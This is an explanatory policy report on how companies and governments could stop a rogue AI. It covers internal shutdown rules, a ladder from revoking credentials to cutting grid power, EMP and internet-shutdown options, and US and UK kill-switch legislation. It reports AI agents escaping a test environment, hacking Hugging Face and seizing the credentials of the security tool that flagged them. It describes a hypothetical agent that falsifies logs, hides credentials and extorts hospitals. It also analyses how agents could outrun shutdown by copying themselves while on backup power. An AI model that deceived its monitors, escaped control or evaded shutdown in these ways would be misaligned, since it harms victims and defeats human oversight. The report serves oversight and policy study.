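Competition makes the decision harder, because a company that shuts down its model may lose customers to a competitor whose model is no safer. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A company would probably lose fewer customers if its competitors shut down their models at the same time. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed in public, though agreeing with such a call is much easier than shutting down a product.

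The July incident only partly supports this argument. OpenAI stopped its research model once it understood the danger, and it accepted delays to other work. The day before it took responsibility for the attack, it had also described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The earlier failures to act seem to have come at least partly from people not understanding what they were seeing, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone weighing lost sales. But neither model had paying customers, so the incident doesn't show how long OpenAI would have hesitated to stop a model that millions of people were using.

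### Rules agreed in advance

A company can make much of the decision before the emergency, which is the best reply to Newman. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". If staff have already agreed which events require a pause, they don't have to argue about revenue during an attack. An on-call engineer who follows the rule also takes less personal risk than one who stops a major project on a hunch.

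Newman largely accepts this and proposes that companies prepare by setting clear criteria for a shutdown, building the means to carry it out everywhere at once, and rehearsing it. They would also warn customers not to use advanced AI for critical systems. Kahana's idea of a kill switch includes ways to "safely degrade" a system, which could make the choice less drastic. For example, a developer might move its customers to an older model while it investigates the new one. The customers would get worse answers for a while but could keep working.

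OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in this direction, but the people who apply it work for OpenAI, and so does anyone who might overrule them. The rule also depends on the monitor recognising an event as severe, which is hardest for behaviour nobody has seen before. Newman would give the authority to an independent body, probably part of government, just as a range safety officer can destroy an off-course rocket without asking its builders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill on developers' ability to shut down their models and cited the incident as an example. Newman considers "we can always shut it down" an extremely questionable safety plan even with all his safeguards in place.

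## Cutting power, buildings and networks

OpenAI's 30-minute rule works only inside OpenAI. If a developer refuses to stop a dangerous agent, or can't because the agent runs on someone else's machines, outsiders have to stop it. They include the building's owner, internet providers and electricity supplier, as well as the government. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what these outsiders could do in the United States. It concludes that the authorities could not legally cut an AI system's power fast enough.

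### A ladder of six steps

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, on which each step is more drastic than the one before.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the agent and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
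| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut the network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection may be enough for the agent, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
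| 6. Cut the building off from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers outside the country |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive step. Many companies may keep servers in the same building, and a power cut would stop them all.

The authorities need this step only when the earlier ones fail, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act, an AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. The last problem is likely to be common, because RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

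If these were unrelated accidents and each happened in one emergency out of ten, all four would happen together in only one out of 10,000. But a capable AI could cause them together, for example by deceiving the people in charge and taking over the computers that would carry out their orders. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had no such plan, but they obtained credentials for the security tool that raised the alert about them.

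### A licensed model in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the early steps fail. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized company, which fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented data-centre capacity. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them as "consulting fees".

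The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent falsifies the logs. The agent has also created new credentials under the company's verified billing account. Nobody has a full list of them, so revoking the known ones doesn't lock it out. The developer can't shut the agent down either. The developer's licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the servers it runs on.

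The building's operator could switch off the rented servers in minutes. But the customer renting them pays its bills, has logs that look normal, and might sue if it were cut off over a false accusation. A cautious operator would probably ask for a court order first, and internet carriers would have similar reasons to wait.

The company could also stop its own agent, and probably would once it believed the victims. The agent is dangerous even if nobody wants it to keep running, because convincing the company that something is wrong may take days or weeks, and during that time the agent adapts faster than the people defending against it.

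Finding the building could add to the delay. The victims see an intruder on their own networks but may have little evidence of where its model is running. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue agent could run in places that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those where it could have been trained.

### Data centres that lose the grid keep running

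Even if the authorities find the right building, cutting its grid connection may not stop the servers. Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power failure won't interrupt customers' work. Colgan and colleagues note that this equipment kept data centres running during two recent events. Northern Virginia, which has the world's best-known cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

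The largest such event began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when part of a high-voltage line came loose. The line's protective equipment correctly switched it off, but the disturbance made data centres across the area disconnect themselves and switch to backup power. About 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid. This raised the voltage, which made roughly another 1,000 megawatts disconnect about a minute later. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the owners moved their data centres back to the grid within 30 minutes.

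The two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres disconnected from the grid in the first event and about 40 in the second. Those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

Nobody was trying to shut these buildings down, but engineers worried about the grid because the data centres disconnected from it too readily. The buildings could carry on working once disconnected, which is a problem for anyone hoping to stop an AI by cutting the power.

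Backup power can keep data centres running for much longer than half an hour. After a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, data centres ran on it for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites Virginia's environmental agency. An official who wanted to stop the servers would therefore have to stop the generators too, by entering the building, persuading the operator to turn them off or keeping fuel trucks away until the fuel ran out. With access to the building or the operator's cooperation, the official could have the servers switched off directly. Cutting grid power therefore achieves little unless the authorities can also get into the building or have time to wait.

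The events also suggest that utilities should be careful about disconnecting a whole cluster at once. In July, PJM's operators had to cut power station output quickly to keep supply and demand in balance. They did so within nine minutes and the grid suffered no serious harm, but utilities planning a disconnection could cut off the buildings in stages.

### What US law allows now

The legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Colgan and colleagues write that if officials decided tomorrow that they had to cut an AI's power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for an emergency in which software in one building harms people thousands of miles away. If private companies won't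 act, the realistic option is to go to court. A judge could eventually order a disconnection, but an agent might copy itself to another site before then.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Department of Energy used a law meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to order utilities not to close old coal plants. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one of those orders, finding that the department's broad reading of "emergency" invited interventions the law did not support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

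An AI agent's attack on a hospital is much more like a sudden emergency than the planned closure of a coal plant is, so the ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a rogue AI. But officials would still be taking a legal risk if they used a law about electricity shortages against dangerous software, unless perhaps the agent was attacking the grid itself.

The US Energy Department has already moved data centres off the grid to save electricity. During a heatwave in July 2026, it told those on the East Coast to use their generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October let an electricity distributor direct its largest customers to use backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These orders free up electricity for other people but don't stop the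 servers, so using them against a rogue agent would only switch it to a generator.

Officials might ignore such legal difficulties if civilisation were at stake. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with moderately dangerous systems, which could do great damage without it being obvious that normal rules should be set aside. They also find that proposals for new shutdown powers focus on who should decide to shut a system down and neglect how to do it.

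### An agent that can move first

Colgan and colleagues assume that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. They accept that some agents apparently can, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Once backup power is included, cutting the grid connection works only if

time to detect the agent + time to get an order + time on backup power < time the agent needs to move

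If detection takes one day, a court order takes two, and the generators run for three, the agent has six days before it loses power. That is far longer than Air and colleagues' agents needed to copy themselves, but finding a suitable server on the open internet could take days, particularly for a large model. Far fewer servers can run a model that needs 24 data-centre chips than one that needs a single chip. An agent with such a large model could, however, leave its weights behind and continue with a different model.

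An agent needs a network connection to copy itself to another site, so it makes sense to cut all the connections at once, before cutting the power. If that works, it no longer matters much that the backup generators can run for days. If someone cuts the grid power first, a capable agent may notice and copy itself to another site while the generators are running.

### A nuclear pulse against a worldwide AI

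Cutting off one building achieves much less once copies are running in many countries. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer examines three extreme options and excludes local ones, such as cutting power to data centres.

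The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a very short burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The pulse could reach up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long.

Each warhead would cover only a limited area at close to full strength. Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed three-quarters of its maximum over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

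15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

It is very uncertain how many computers the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would destroy. A windowless metal-sided building weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more harm to power lines, which would leave the AI without electricity once its generators ran out of fuel. But people would also lose power and communications, which they would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

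Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, because it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met. If the authorities know which data centres or regions to target, cutting the power there would be better.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating existing ones. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine.

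| Target | What it does | Whose cooperation a shutdown needs | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The border gateway protocol | Networks use it to tell one another which routes lead to which addresses | Nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| The domain name system | It translates website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers | Use the numerical addresses directly |
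| Exchanges and undersea cables | They physically connect networks and continents | The operators of over 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of cables | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

Attacking the domain name system looks the most manageable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep their own copies of the address records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would have great trouble using the internet, but a capable AI might be barely affected, because the system exists mainly to give people names that are easier to remember than numbers.

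Cutting physical connections would be harder for an AI to avoid. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, home to many of the buildings that switched to generators in July 2026. But Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in time to counter a rogue AI, because traffic has too many alternative routes.

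Even a partial shutdown of the internet would do enormous harm, because banks, utilities, traffic control, emergency services and armed forces all depend on it. It also wouldn't remove the AI, since copies with their own weights would keep running, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet to coordinate the search. The shutdown could still help by stopping the copies from multiplying, so even a slow clean-up would reduce their number. Whether that would be worth the damage depends on how long the clean-up took, and cleaning up the Conficker worm took years.

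### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that spread from machine to machine, as the rogue AI does. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would occupy computers and waste their processing power so the rogue AI couldn't use it. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

In principle, either could reach any machine that the rogue AI could. Both would need to be very good at hacking, and digital vermin would also have to keep changing as the rogue AI adapted to them. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

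A more basic problem with a hunter/killer AI is that it would need enough independence to beat a capable rogue AI while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible. If so, deploying such an AI could create a second rogue AI. Even if it behaved as intended, it would take over or alter other people's computers, including some in countries that had not agreed to this.

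An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would have a major advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered machines. That is one reason to take the idea seriously despite the risks. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. If governments used all three, Vermeer would start with AI tools, then restrict the internet, and keep the nuclear pulse as a last resort.

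No one has tested these verdicts by experiment. Finding out what a nuclear pulse would do to modern data centres would require setting one off, and nobody has built the AI tools. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. Its main conclusion is that existing tools probably wouldn't defeat a worldwide rogue AI, so governments need to prevent one from spreading.

### Finding out who is attacking

All of these options assume that governments know they are fighting a rogue AI. RAND tested how people might respond before they knew that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts.

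Each exercise began after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the agents could spread further. The government could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China could start a confrontation with a country whose help it urgently needed.

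The players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of important infrastructure, isolating data centres the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down such machines, and were unsure which ones it should unplug first. Some wanted physical switches built in, in case the attackers had taken over the machines' software.

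The exercise is better evidence about what officials would want to know than about how long they would take to find out, because the organisers told the players the answer in the second round. In one real case, OpenAI's July incident, a week passed between Hugging Face cutting off its attackers and the two companies working out whose agents they were. If the government had wanted to cut the attackers' power during that week, it would not have known which building to choose.

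### When local action is enough

Vermeer told Hall in September 2026 that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and this fits what happened in July. Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own, it could stop them on its servers without help from a utility or a court. Destroying electronics across a continent or shutting down the internet would have been far out of proportion.

Those favourable conditions may not last. If a company had refused to stop its model, the authorities would have faced the legal delays that Colgan and colleagues describe. If an agent had installed itself on a single rented server abroad, even a perfect shutdown in the United States would have left it running.

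Local action could also matter against an AI that has spread worldwide, since every copy still runs on a machine in a particular place. Vermeer's three options look so unpromising partly because Vermeer assumes the United States has to act alone and without preparation. Governments and companies that had agreed on a plan beforehand could shut down data centres and networks in many countries at once, with much less damage than a nuclear pulse would cause. They would still have to find the copies, and a country that refused to take part could shelter some of them. Players in RAND's 2025 exercises said the United States had not built the capabilities to carry out such a plan even within its own borders.

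## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

In the summer of 2026, no US law required AI companies to be able to shut down their own models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Such an order works only if it goes to someone who controls the machines running the model, but no one controls the machines running some copies, and thousands of different people control those running others.

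### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At the prices Air and colleagues quote for H100 chips, that is about 10,000 chips running for three and a half to five and a half months. Because the limit is in dollars, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching it if cloud prices halved. DHS would determine the price, but it isn't clear whether the bill would still cover a model that was over the limit when it was trained if prices later fell.

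A company has duties under the bill only if it operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

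The revenue condition may leave a gap for new models. Read literally, it would give the developer of a model released this March no duties for that model until next January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing last year. DHS could close the gap by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together, if the wording allows it.

DHS would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days, and again every year. Among other factors, it would have to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". This is the only part of the bill that deals with the difference between open-weight and closed models, and it would not require DHS to do more than consider the factor.

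A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down". In July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of its research model, and it isn't clear whether a company that missed such a version would have met the standard. It would probably escape punishment anyway, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

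### Incidents, orders and fines

DHS could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

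Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In that time, an agent that took an hour per attempt could try to copy itself 360 times. DHS could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way.

Before ordering anything, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. In a statement that Rep. Ted Lieu's office published with *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, described the power as covering any deployed system that poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The bill's text is narrower, since a risk alone isn't enough for an order. But the difference may matter little in practice, because three of the four kinds of incident don't require anyone to have been harmed.

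The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company that received one would have to keep the model's weights and activity records, warn users and operators as far as it could, and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Keeping the weights would help investigators, but it also means a stored copy would survive every shutdown under the bill.

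A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue condition would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. But a company with $36.5 billion a year in AI revenue takes in $100 million a day, and if obeying meant switching off its main product, it could lose less by paying the fine. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it much harder to treat disobeying a judge's order as a business expense.

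### Who could obey an order

The table applies the bill to four places where a dangerous copy might be running.

| Where the model runs | Who could receive an order | What the order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model on its developer's servers | The developer | Every copy the developer can find |
| A licensed model on a mid-sized customer's servers | The developer, but probably not the customer | The developer's own copies, and the customer's only if the developer kept remote control |
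| An open-weight model under thousands of operators | Hosts that earn at least $500 million a year from it | Those hosts' copies |
| A copy on hijacked machines abroad | Nobody who controls the machines | Nothing on those machines |

The US government has already got a developer to suspend closed models without a kill-switch law. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had very advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all its customers until 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law and presents the bill as a better tool. The bill might not have applied, though, because advanced hacking ability is not one of its four kinds of incident. DHS would have had to wait until one of the models did something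 wrong.

A shutdown order might not stop every copy of a licensed model, as Colgan and colleagues' example of a hacking agent on rented servers shows. The mid-sized company that runs the agent almost certainly earns less than $500 million from the model, so DHS couldn't send it an order. DHS could send one to the developer, but the bill may not require a developer to keep control over copies on its customers' machines. If DHS decided that the bill does require this, developers would have to build remote shutdown into licensed models before delivering them. Otherwise, the developer could fully obey the order while the hacking agent kept running. A large licensee would be easier to deal with, because a cloud company that made $500 million a year from reselling the model would receive its own order and could carry it out.

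Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". The text goes slightly further than that because it doesn't exempt them. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model would have to be able to stop it, provided the model had cost enough to train. But if a thousand operators each earned $5 million a year from the model, none of them would have any duties under the bill, even though they would earn $5 billion a year between them. Someone running the model at home would have no duties either.

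DHS could later try to extend the definitions to developers that publish their weights. These developers would then have to keep the ability to shut down their models, which they lose when they publish the weights, so the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the largest models. That might be the right policy for some of them, but it is a much bigger step than requiring an off switch, and Congress would probably want to decide it openly. The ban also wouldn't recall files that people had already downloaded.

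The bill could do least about a copy on hijacked machines abroad. DHS could investigate in other countries where the law allowed it, but it could send orders only to covered companies. The machines' owners aren't AI companies, and they may not know the copy is there. The duty to report would still help somewhat, because if a hosted model obtained its own weights, the developer would have to tell DHS, which could warn other governments.

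### The exclusion for testing

The sponsors present the bill partly as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but it fits that attack poorly. The bill excludes all four kinds of incident if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system, in a controlled environment, to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch and that OpenAI had not released the model involved.

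OpenAI could therefore have argued that DHS had no power to intervene. DHS could have answered that a test stops being controlled once the agents are inside another company's computers. DHS's reading seems more sensible, but "other structured testing" is undefined, so a company that wanted to delay could dispute its meaning. DHS would have had a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than over the research model that did most of the damage.

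The timing may explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a draft date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility.

Excluding tests makes sense because companies provoke models into misbehaving so that they can fix the problems, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a government order. The exclusion could protect that work even if it ended once an agent affected anyone outside the test.

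### California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", defined as stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control.

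Developers of open-weight models had feared that they would be held responsible for copies on other people's computers, so Wiener added the words about control as a concession, to make clear that they would not. A developer could therefore have met SB 1047's standard for a "full shutdown" while thousands of copies ran elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have been better suited than the AI Kill Switch Act to what happened at OpenAI, because its shutdown duty began before training and so applied to models that no customer had ever used. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down everything a customer was running, if that customer rented enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. A shutdown order could then also have gone to the cluster's operator, though the mid-sized company in the hacking example would rent far too little computing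 power for this duty to apply. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, even in an emergency, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million limit and has become stronger as small models have improved. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require an off switch.

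### Abuse of power and disruption

Opponents of the federal bill worry that a government might misuse it. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warned that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". For example, a president could use it to punish a company that had refused a contract or whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers.

DHS could not quite order a shutdown "on a whim", because it would need an incident, would have to report each order to Congress, and could lose in court. But the definition of an incident is loose enough for an unscrupulous official to abuse. AI models often do things their developers didn't intend, and on a broad reading a chatbot that ignored its instructions in a "high-stakes context" could qualify. DHS itself would decide whether an incident had occurred, and the company would have to obey while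 it appealed. Even if the company won, a model that stayed offline for two months could lose most of its customers.

Supporters can reply that officials already have ways to stop a model, as Anthropic found in June, and that a law written for this purpose at least comes with limits and a right of appeal. This is a good argument for having such a law, but also for tightening this one. Congress could make an order expire after about a week unless a judge extended it, which would still let DHS act within hours.

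The other common objection is that a shutdown would hurt people who rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the problem of how businesses would keep running if the government stopped a model they use. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul was talking about a different bill, and under Lieu and Moran's, the maker of the prescription software would almost certainly be too small to have any duties. But if the software relied on a large company's model, it would stop working when that model did, perhaps without anyone having warned the doctors.

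The bill partly deals with this by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, along with milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are sensible, but DHS would not have to use them. A hospital would be safer if its supplier had to keep an older model ready and practise switching to it.

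Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature and would prefer mandatory monitoring. He told NBC News that AI systems don't yet take over computers by themselves in a way that people can't stop, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Gates is right that nobody has reported a population of AI copies that people couldn't stop. But OpenAI's agents did take over other companies' computers in July, and they were easy to stop only because their weights stayed at OpenAI. If Gates is right about the present, lawmakers have a reason to pass a law soon, while most dangerous models still have an owner who can obey it. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, because DHS can't order a company to stop something that no one has noticed.

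DW reports that others worry a capable model could bypass its kill switch. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, but its remedy is to order the same company to use the switch that has just failed. After that, the government would have to fall back on cutting power and networks, where its legal powers are weak.

### Congress after the summer

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and have to be introduced again. Its prospects might be better in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. President Trump has threatened to veto bills led by Democrats, although Giella notes that AI is one of the few subjects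 on which the parties still work together.

The Senate has done less. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked it to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy's bill would have required a kill switch in any advanced model on sale in the United States but left the decision to use it with the company. This would have helped a company that wanted to stop its model and couldn't, but it would have given the government no new power to compel a company that refused.

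Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards agency develop ways to track AI agents, identify who built and runs them, and revoke their access. Those standards could help people find dangerous agents, which a shutdown order can't do. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A ban could prevent the worst cases, but it wouldn't provide a way to stop models that already exist.

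In mid-September, none of these bills had a date for a vote, even though the heads of several AI companies were asking for regulation. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner explained that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Britain's refusal

In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for a similar power to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system as a last resort, replying that it "cannot simply turn AI off".

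That is largely correct, since many of the models that British people use run in other countries and no government can recall published weights. But it is a weak argument against having the power at all. The case for a last-resort power is that a British court can punish the operator of a model running in a British data centre, and that ministers should know before an emergency who may give that operator an order. Without such a law, they could lose days looking for a legal basis, as American officials might if they tried to cut a data centre's power. The government could have accepted a power with limited reach and said plainly what it wouldn't cover.

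On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. He has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

Countries could do both at once. The international part matters because no national law can reach a copy on hijacked machines abroad, so stopping it depends on the government of the country where the machines are. Principles alone wouldn't be enough. Each country would also need to give an official the power to disconnect machines on its territory, and agree to use that power quickly when another government asked.

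## Monitoring the chips and data centres that AI runs on

An official with the power to disconnect a machine still has to know that it exists, where it is and who controls it. Searching for the chips is more useful than searching for a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights file can copy it without telling anybody. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes what has become the standard case for governing AI through compute, the computing power needed to train and run models.

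### Why chips are easier to watch than files

The argument depends on four properties of AI chips. Thousands of them in one building need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can take back a file once it is public. Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they are. Very few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines TSMC relied on to print them, and NVIDIA designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. Google and Amazon now design many of their own chips, but a government could still find out where most new chips go by asking a handful of companies.

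Monitoring can shorten the search for a dangerous AI, though it doesn't stop the AI by itself. If investigators can trace an attack to a particular model, and records show which company's servers it runs on, they can ask that company to switch it off at once. Sastry and colleagues compare this to having a hosting company take down an illegal website whose owner is unknown.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

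Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would do as many calculations per second. Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of the world's total, which was therefore around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total had tripled in a year, so it is probably much larger by now.

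Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. This concentration would help anyone who had to order a shutdown, since orders to five companies could cover most of the world's AI computing power. But everyone else owned the remaining 24% or so, nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. At two H100s per copy, that is enough to run more than 2 million copies of a model like the 122-billion-parameter Qwen that Air and colleagues tested.

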